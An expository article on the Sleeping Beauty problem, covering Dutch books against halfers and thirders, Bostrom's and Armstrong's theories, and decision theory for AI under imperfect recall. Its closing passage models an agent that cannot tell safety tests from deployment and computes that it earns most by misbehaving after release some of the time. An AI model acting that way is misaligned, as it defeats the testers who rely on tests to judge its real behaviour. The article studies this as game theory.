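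An unstable credence also exposes an EDT halfer to a sure loss, because she is protected from Briggs's Dutch book against EDT thirders only while her credence in heads stays at 1/2. In Technicolor Beauty, seeing the coloured paper changes that credence to 1/3, the same as a thirder's. If she expects to bet the same way whether she sees red or blue, she then values the book's waking bet as EDT thirders do, and accepts it.

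### White, black and grey

Conitzer designed a case in which halfers can't avoid a sure loss by adjusting their credences. The researchers always wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, with the usual memory loss in between. One coin decides whether her Monday room is white or black. A second coin, marked "grey" on one side and "opposite" on the other, decides whether her Tuesday room is grey or whichever of white and black she didn't have on Monday.

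Before the experiment, the bookmaker sells her bet 1, which costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands grey. Every time she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her bet 2, which costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin lands opposite. He offers nothing in a grey room. The four colour sequences are equally likely.

| | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
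| Bet 1 | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Bet 2, Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Bet 2, Tuesday | none | +9 | +9 | none |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Bet 1 has an expected payout of 21 and costs 20, so everyone takes it. Now suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Three of the four sequences include exactly one white room and the fourth includes none, so the Halfer Rule and the Thirder Rule both give each of the three a credence of 1/3. So does the random-draw version of halfing, because Beauty now wakes twice in every world. Her credence that the second coin landed opposite is therefore 2/3.

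A CDT agent values bet 2 at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses it. An EDT agent reasons that if she accepts here, she almost certainly accepts in the black room too, because the two situations differ only in the colour of the walls. If the second coin landed opposite, she will gain 18 in all, so she values the bet at

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

and accepts. In a black room she does the same, and she loses 2 in every world. The bookmaker needs to know only the colour of the room, which she can see for herself, and she would still accept if he had explained the whole scheme to her on Sunday.

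Before the experiment, always accepting bet 2 has an expected value of 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, so the problem arises when she sees the white walls. Conitzer attributes it to a biased selection of worlds. White walls rule out the sequence black-then-grey, the only one in which accepting in a black room loses money, so she still counts her black-room bets but only in the worlds where they win.

He also explains that Briggs's proof does not prevent this because it covers only a Beauty who has the same information at every waking. From a CDT thirder's point of view, an EDT halfer makes two mistakes. She counts an act once for every waking *like* this one, and she fails to give extra credence to worlds with more wakings *indistinguishable* from this one. In ordinary Sleeping Beauty cases these are the same wakings, so the mistakes cancel. But wakings in white and black rooms are alike and easy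 to tell apart, so she makes the first mistake without the second to cancel it.

The argument depends on Beauty's choice in the white room being evidence about her choice in the black one. An EDT halfer could deny this by supposing that a brain scan has shown that she makes the two decisions with separate parts of her brain. Conitzer replies that we could equally suppose a scan has shown that the colour doesn't influence her decisions, and one such case is enough to raise a problem for EDT. He thinks it is sensible to assume the link by default, even without a scan. Someone who sees Kim being kind to a person on her left should expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless there is a special reason not to, such as Kim having poor hearing in one ear.

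The reply succeeds, and it would succeed even if the link between her two decisions were much weaker. Let d be the amount by which accepting in the white room raises her probability of accepting in the black one. Accepting is then better than refusing by 6d − 2, which is positive whenever d is above 1/3. To avoid the sure loss, an EDT halfer has to regard her decisions in two almost identical rooms as nearly unrelated.

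The Dutch book doesn't need memory loss either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account and cannot communicate. The researchers wake one twin when the original Beauty would have woken in a white room and the other when she would have woken in a black one. Each twin values the bet at 4, and together they are certain to lose 2. Conitzer accepts that a sure loss for two people is less clearly irrational than a sure loss for one, since rational players do badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the twins, unlike those players, want the same thing. An EDT supporter could restrict the theory to cases such as Newcomb's problem, where a choice is evidence about the surroundings and not about similar choices. Conitzer doubts that anyone can draw that line coherently, and the restriction would also remove the halfer's defence against Hitchcock, which relies on evidence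 about a similar choice.

### How safe is the CDT thirder?

CDT thirders do much better when the wakings are independent of each other. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, calls a game *additive* if Beauty's actions do not affect how often she wakes or what she knows at later wakings, and if each action's effect on her total payoff does not depend on her other actions. He proves that in every additive game a CDT thirder maximises her ex ante payoff, which is the payoff she would expect, before the experiment, from a plan for all her wakings.

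The proof divides the ex ante payoff into contributions from individual wakings, each weighted by the probability of the coin result that leads to it. A thirder's credences over the wakings she can't tell apart are proportional to those weights, so the choice that looks best to her at the time is also the best choice to plan in advance. Unlike Briggs's proof, this one allows her information to vary, so it covers cases with coloured papers and rooms. If she knows the scheme in advance and the bookmaker offers the same bet at wakings she can't tell apart, she will never accept a set of additive bets that guarantees a loss, because she can always get zero by refusing every bet.

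Each of the other pairings fails in some additive game. In the simplest example, Beauty presses Left or Right at each waking of the original experiment. Left pays 3 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 if it landed tails. A CDT halfer values Left at 3/2 and Right at 1, so she presses Left. But always pressing Right is worth 1/2 × (2 + 2) = 2 per experiment, against 3/2 for always pressing Left. A CDT thirder values Left at 1 and Right at 4/3, so she correctly presses Right. If Left pays 5 instead of 3, always pressing Left becomes the better plan. But an EDT thirder values Left at 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, so she still presses Right.

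An EDT halfer chooses the worse policy in a game with a fair three-sided coin. She wakes in the first room after heads, in the second room after tails, and once in each room after edge. At each waking she presses Left or Right. Left pays 3 after heads or tails, and Right pays 2 at each waking after edge. Always pressing Left has an expected payoff of 2, compared with 4/3 for always pressing Right. But in the first room she gives heads and edge 1/2 each and treats her choice as evidence that she makes the same choice in the other room. She values Left at 1/2 × 3 = 3/2 and Right at 1/2 × 4 = 2, so she presses Right. The same reasoning leads her to press Right in the second room.

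Conitzer warns against concluding that 1/3 must be the right credence just because it earns the most money. The philosopher James Shaw had used a Waking Game, with one waking after heads and four after tails, to argue that thirding leads to the wrong choice, because a CDT thirder gets 200 dollars while another plan has an expected value of 250. Conitzer answers with Three Awakenings, a game with no coin. Beauty wakes on three days and presses Left or Right each time. She gets 200 dollars if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and 100 if three times.

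She assumes that she does the same thing at both other wakings. If she presses Left at those, pressing Right now gets her 300 instead of 200. If she presses Right at those, pressing Right now gets her 100 instead of nothing. Under CDT she therefore presses Right every time and gets 100, although always pressing Left would have got her 200. Her credences can't explain the lower payoff, because nobody disputes that she should give each day 1/3.

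In a second version, the researchers first toss a coin with a 99% chance of heads. After heads they run the same game, and after tails they pay her 100 for each press of Left. If Beauty has the odds right, she still presses Right and can expect 99. If she has them backwards and is nearly sure of tails, she presses Left and can expect 201. She can expect about twice as much with the false belief as with the true one, which is a good reason not to judge credences by winnings in games like this.

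If Beauty may randomise, CDT also permits her to press Right with a probability of about 0.15 at each waking. This is the best plan she could make in advance, worth about 221 on average. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best plan is always compatible with CDT and thirding in games of this kind. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) extend this result to other problems in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* But always pressing Right is just as compatible with CDT, so following CDT does not guarantee that she will end up with the better plan.

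Subtracting 200 from every payoff and letting pressing Right mean accepting an offer turns Three Awakenings into a sure loss. Refusing every time now pays 0, accepting once gains 100, accepting twice loses 200 and accepting three times loses 100. A Beauty who follows CDT accepts every time, by the same reasoning as before, and loses 100. Halfers and thirders lose the same amount because there is no coin for them to disagree about. This is consistent with both proofs of safety, which assume that what one bet pays does not depend on whether she accepts the others.

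Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, constructs a Dutch book against CDT thirders in a generalised version of the Sleeping Beauty experiment. He argues that they are vulnerable because CDT lets the value of outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible influence her decision. In Three Awakenings, for example, Beauty is tempted by the prize of 300 for pressing Right exactly once, although she is certain that she makes the same choice at every awakening.

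Korzukhin's Dutch book must break one of the conditions of Conitzer's theorem. Generalising the experiment does not break any, because the theorem already allows any number of wakings and any chance process for deciding them. The diagnosis suggests that the missing condition is independence between wakings, because in an additive game the payoffs of impossible combinations don't affect whether accepting a bet looks better than refusing it. If so, the CDT thirder is still safe in the ordinary betting cases, but that safety depends on a restriction that bookmakers need not respect. CDT has trouble elsewhere too. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a Newcomb-like choice in which a CDT agent voluntarily loses money on average, and extends it to a diachronic Dutch book.

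Korzukhin's book and Briggs's book against EDT thirders together expose every thirder to a sure loss, and Korzukhin offers this as a purely decision-theoretic argument for halfing. His book and Hitchcock's together expose every follower of CDT to a sure loss. Anyone who accepts both conclusions has to be an EDT halfer, and she will lose 2 in Conitzer's coloured rooms unless she can explain why her choice in a white room is such weak evidence about her choice in a black one.

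## How was this work used at the Future of Humanity Institute and in decision theory for AI?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, in 2005, and it closed in 2024. Its researchers worked on questions about humanity's future, including how likely we are to go extinct. A well-known argument about extinction has much the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, so the researchers had a practical reason to care about the answer.

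According to the *Doomsday argument*, our early place in history is evidence that history will be short. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that ordinary evidence favours neither. Someone who thinks of herself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion if the total is small, and a 1 in 2,000 chance if it is large. Finding that she is among them should make her about 99.9% sure of the small total. Lewis's Beauty reasons the same way. The experiment is shorter if the coin lands heads, so learning that it is Monday, an early day in the experiment, raises her credence in heads to 2/3.

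Thirders can escape this conclusion by adopting the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), which generalises their view. Under SIA, people should reason as if they were random draws from all the observers who might exist, so a hypothesis gains credence in proportion to the number of observers it implies. This gives the larger total an initial thousandfold advantage, which cancels the thousandfold penalty for our early place.

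### Bostrom's hybrid model

In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2007) argues that 1/3 and Lewis's 1/2 both have absurd consequences. He uses the example of a presumptuous philosopher against thirders. Physicists have two theories left, one implying a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when the philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the larger universe a trillion times more likely. Bostrom thinks Elga's reasoning leads to the same conclusion if the theories differ in how many observers share one's exact subjective state.

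To argue against Lewis, he imagines a Beauty who wakes on Monday, learns the day, and can bet on ten tosses of a fair coin. If all ten land heads, she wins $1,000 and the experiment ends. Otherwise she loses $100,000 and the researchers wake her on a million more days, with the usual memory loss. The chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024. But a Beauty who follows Lewis reasons that if the tosses were not all heads, she would almost certainly be on a later day. Learning that it is Monday therefore makes her more than 99% sure of ten heads, and she takes the bet.

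Bostrom's hybrid model, a form of double-halving, avoids both results because Beauty's credence in heads stays at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. This seems to violate conditionalization.

Bostrom replies that this misdescribes what she learns. He divides her life into *agent-parts*, or stages with different evidence. If the researchers are going to tell her on Monday what day it is, there are five stages rather than three, because each Monday has one before the news and one after. On hearing the news, Beauty learns that she is in one of the informed Monday stages, not that she is in one of the uninformed ones. A moment earlier she gave this a probability of zero, so her old credence in heads given this new fact is zero divided by zero. The rule therefore does not apply, and she cannot break it. The heads and tails worlds each contain one informed stage, and she gives each stage a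 credence of 1/2.

This keeps to the rule as worded, but the same argument would apply whenever anyone learns anything, because an informed stage then replaces an uninformed one. Bostrom accepts this and says that the textbook rule is a shorthand that works when the change of stage has no bearing on the question. But to know whether it has a bearing on Beauty's coin, we would already need to know whether she should move to 2/3. The model's real support comes from the two absurd cases, and Bostrom describes his defence of its consistency as tentative.

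The model gives a different answer if Beauty goes through the experiment several times and cannot tell which run she is in. With two runs, the four possible pairs of results are equally likely, and the share of wakings that follow heads is 1 for two heads, 1/3 for one head and 0 for none. Her credence that the coin in her present run landed heads is therefore

1/4 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0) = 5/12

and it approaches 1/3 as the number of runs grows. Bostrom offers this as his answer to thirders who count wakings over many runs. It does mean that another week's coin affects what she should think about this week's.

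A referee objected that a bookmaker can exploit Beauty if she follows the model. The bookmaker sleeps and forgets as she does. At every waking he offers a bet that gains her 10 if it is Monday and the coin lands heads, loses her 20 if it is Monday and the coin lands tails, and pays nothing on Tuesday. She considers the bet fair because she values it at 1/2 × 10 − 1/4 × 20 = 0. Once they both know that it is Monday, he offers another fair bet, which gains her 15 on tails and loses her 15 on heads. She loses 5 overall whether the coin lands heads or tails.

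Bostrom answers that Beauty should refuse the first bet and keep her credence. Memory loss would make her accept it twice after tails and only once after heads, and it is sensible to be wary of such bets. A person who is 90% sure that the trillionth decimal digit of π is not 7 may still refuse to bet on this at even money if she must repeat the bet a hundred times when the digit is 7. The comparison is inexact, because Beauty's Tuesday bet pays nothing and so doesn't add to her loss. The EDT halfer has a better reason for refusing. If Beauty accepts now, she also accepts on Monday, so the bet is worth 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5. A follower of CDT who adopted the hybrid model would still lose the 5.

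### Armstrong's Anthropic Decision Theory

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher at the institute, left Beauty's credence out of his theory. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) revises the version he first set out in 2011. He observes that CDT thirders and EDT halfers generally make the same choices, so nobody can infer Beauty's credence from her behaviour. He also objects that the Dutch books of Hitchcock and Briggs rely on an unstated assumption about how much Beauty cares, at one waking, about what happens to her at another.

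Armstrong's theory uses only the ordinary probabilities of the coin, Beauty's preferences, and the fact that identical wakings lead to identical choices, all of which both camps accept. Suppose that at every waking she can pay x pounds for a coupon that returns 1 pound if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she works out which policy she wants her later selves to follow, and he assumes that she can commit them to it. The two purchases after tails both count if she cares about her total winnings, but they count as one if she cares about the average per waking.

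Armstrong also considers a version in which the coin decides how many people to create. Tails creates two identical people. Heads creates only one of the two, with an overall probability of 1/4 for each. A selfish person might care only about her own body or, when only one person exists, about whichever psychologically identical person that is.

| What the agent cares about | Expected value of buying at price x | Highest price worth paying |
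|---|---|---|
| Total over all wakings | 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| Average over wakings | 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
| Her own body | 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4 | 2/3 |
| Her psychological equivalent | 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x | 1/2 |

So an agent who believes only that the coin is fair can have either a thirder's price or a halfer's. The averaging agent's price, however, changes if her average also includes other people. With n others, her highest price is 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n). This is about 0.65 for ten others, and with many more she bets almost exactly like a thirder.

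The theory relies on what Armstrong calls a *linking*, a restriction on which combinations of choices two agents can make. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true when both agents believe it. For Beauty's wakings, "We shall choose alike" is self-confirming, but "We shall choose differently" is not, because two identical agents who believed it would still choose alike. An agent who follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility with the ordinary probabilities. A supporter of CDT will object that this implicitly relies on EDT. Armstrong answers that even CDT agents would want other people, and their own future copies, to behave this way.

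He claims only that following the theory brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal way to decide. It is incomplete for agents who differ, because they need a fair way to divide what they gain by cooperating, and he leaves aside decisions that are only probably linked. The theory also doesn't determine what Beauty's credence should be.

That omission matters when he returns to the Doomsday argument. Suppose an agent who cares about average welfare can choose between two coupons. One pays out if humanity survives and becomes numerous, and the other pays out on an unrelated event of equal probability. She prefers the second, because a pound raises the average more when fewer people share it. She behaves as if she feared extinction, even though her probabilities are ordinary. This explains the behaviour well, but somebody who wants to know how likely extinction is, and has no bet to make,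 may feel that Armstrong hasn't answered their question.

### Programs that forget

Memory loss and duplication are ordinary for software, though unusual for people. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) give several examples in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. A driving assistant might have to judge how good a driver is without storing information about him. Users may run many copies of one program, none of which has access to the others' data. Developers may also test a program in simulation before they release it, and the released copy then has no record of what it did in the test. Forgetting is also easier to model in software, because an engineer can state exactly what a program will forget, while human forgetting follows no clear rule.

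Researchers on AI alignment had already taken up the problem through *updateless decision theory* (UDT). A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every observation. Before observing anything, an agent that follows UDT finds the policy with the best expected result, and then follows it. Armstrong describes his theory as the version of UDT for problems like Beauty's.

Jessica Taylor connected UDT with thirding in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, a post on the research website Alignment Forum. Taylor's agent receives an observation at each step, acts, and forgets, so its policy can depend only on the current observation. Under SIA, the agent's credence that it is in a given state is proportional to the number of times it expects to be in that state with that observation. Taylor proved that an agent using CDT with SIA never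 gains by departing once from any optimal policy that it expects to follow everywhere else.

The proof starts by assuming that CDT with SIA prefers some other action. Shifting a tiny amount of probability to that action changes the policy's ex ante value, to a first approximation, by the expected number of visits to each state times the gain from switching once there, summed over the states. The CDT agent has calculated the same sum, up to a positive factor, and found that it is a gain. The shift would therefore improve the policy, so the policy wasn't optimal. This is essentially Piccione and Rubinstein's result, carried over to a setting close to the ones AI researchers use. The converse is false, because CDT can endorse a much worse policy as well as the best one, as Three Awakenings showed.

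Caspar Oesterheld commented that a matching result holds for EDT. The double-halfer divides each world's credence among the wakings in it, and EDT adds those wakings together again. The two steps cancel, so the best policy passes this test too. His proof assumes that a choice is evidence only about choices made on the same observation. The result fails if a choice is also evidence about choices made on different observations, as in Conitzer's example of the white and black rooms.

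### Counting the evidence twice

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, argues that an agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) should not update on its observations before it calculates expected utility. Suppose an agent gives a mathematical statement a probability of 1/2, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time outputs "true". The agent can take a bet that gains $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false, which is a terrible bet at 99% confidence.

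Now suppose that N copies of the agent face the same choice with calculators of their own, and that it cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies have seen "true"; if it is false, only 0.01N have. The agent updates to 99% and, as EDT requires, counts every copy that will choose as it does:

0.99 × 0.99N × 1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × 1,000 = 0.88N

It takes the bet. The calculator's reliability has entered once through the agent's credence and again through the number of copies, much as the extra tails waking enters twice for Briggs's EDT thirder. If the agent leaves the probability at 1/2 and lets the number of copies do the work, the value is

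0.5 × 0.99N × 1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × 1,000 = −4.5N

and it refuses. Nobody has lost any memory here, and the number of copies is the same whether the statement is true or false.

A double-halfer would avoid this trap. With so many copies, some see "true" in either world, so the observation doesn't rule out either world and her credence stays at 1/2. In Conitzer's case the white walls do rule out a world, but if she refused to update even on that, she would turn down his second bet.

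The drawback of never updating is that an agent may give up money to help a copy that, judging by what the agent has seen, does not exist. Christiano thinks this is a question about the agent's values, though he is less sure of this part of his argument.

### Searching for good policies

Tewolde and colleagues, who cite Elga, Hitchcock, Briggs and Conitzer, turn Briggs's two safe pairings into methods for solving games. A strategy is an equilibrium for CDT with thirding if the player never gains by deviating once. It is an equilibrium for EDT with double-halving if she never gains by making the same change at every point she cannot distinguish from the present one. The best strategy is always an equilibrium for EDT with double-halving, and every such equilibrium is also one for CDT with thirding.

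The gaps between them can be large. In one game the player chooses L, C or R in one kind of situation and X or Y in another, and her expected payoff is

5lrx + ry

where each small letter is the probability of the corresponding action. Choosing C and X earns 0, but no single deviation improves on it, so CDT with thirding accepts it. EDT with double-halving rejects it, because mixing L and R equally would earn 5/4. Yet EDT accepts R and Y, which earn only 1. This definition of EDT holds the player's choices in all other kinds of situation fixed, so it sets Conitzer's objection aside without answering it.

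Finding the best strategy is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in general, and finding even an approximate EDT equilibrium is hard. CDT equilibria appear to be easier to find. At a CDT equilibrium, no small change in probabilities brings a first-order gain, so a program can search for one with gradient methods like those used in machine learning. The 2023 paper ends by asking whether this supports CDT with thirding for some purposes. Easier computation may be a good reason to use the pair when searching for policies, but it isn't evidence about how a coin landed.

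In games with several players, forgetting can leave no stable outcome. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe a footballer who picks a side for her penalty, forgets it, and has to pick again. She scores only if both picks match and the goalkeeper goes the other way. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will guard it. If she picks at random each time, her two picks often don't match, and she would do better to settle on a side.

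This work has since become experimental. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, compare algorithms on 61 problems and cite Briggs's paper on Beauty. A commercial solver that guarantees the best strategy could finish only small problems. Regret matching, a family of methods from poker-playing AI, usually found CDT equilibria much faster than standard gradient descent. In the reported cases where the best possible value was known, the equilibria reached it, but the researchers also constructed a game in which all these methods settle on an arbitrarily bad equilibrium.

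Some of the problems concern safety testing. In one, an agent earns 10 for misbehaving after its release and 1 for behaving well. Before that, a tester may run it in simulation up to twice, and it gets nothing if it misbehaves there. The agent cannot tell a test from the real thing. If each test takes place with probability 4/5, and the agent behaves well with probability p whenever it acts, its expected payoff is

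(1/5 + 4p/25 + 16p²/25) × (10 − 9p)

Always behaving well earns 1 and always misbehaving earns 2. The best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which earns about 2.43. But always misbehaving is also an equilibrium under CDT with thirding, because an agent that expects always to misbehave values behaving well just once at 1.8 and misbehaving at 2. An algorithm that looks only for CDT equilibria could therefore settle on either policy.
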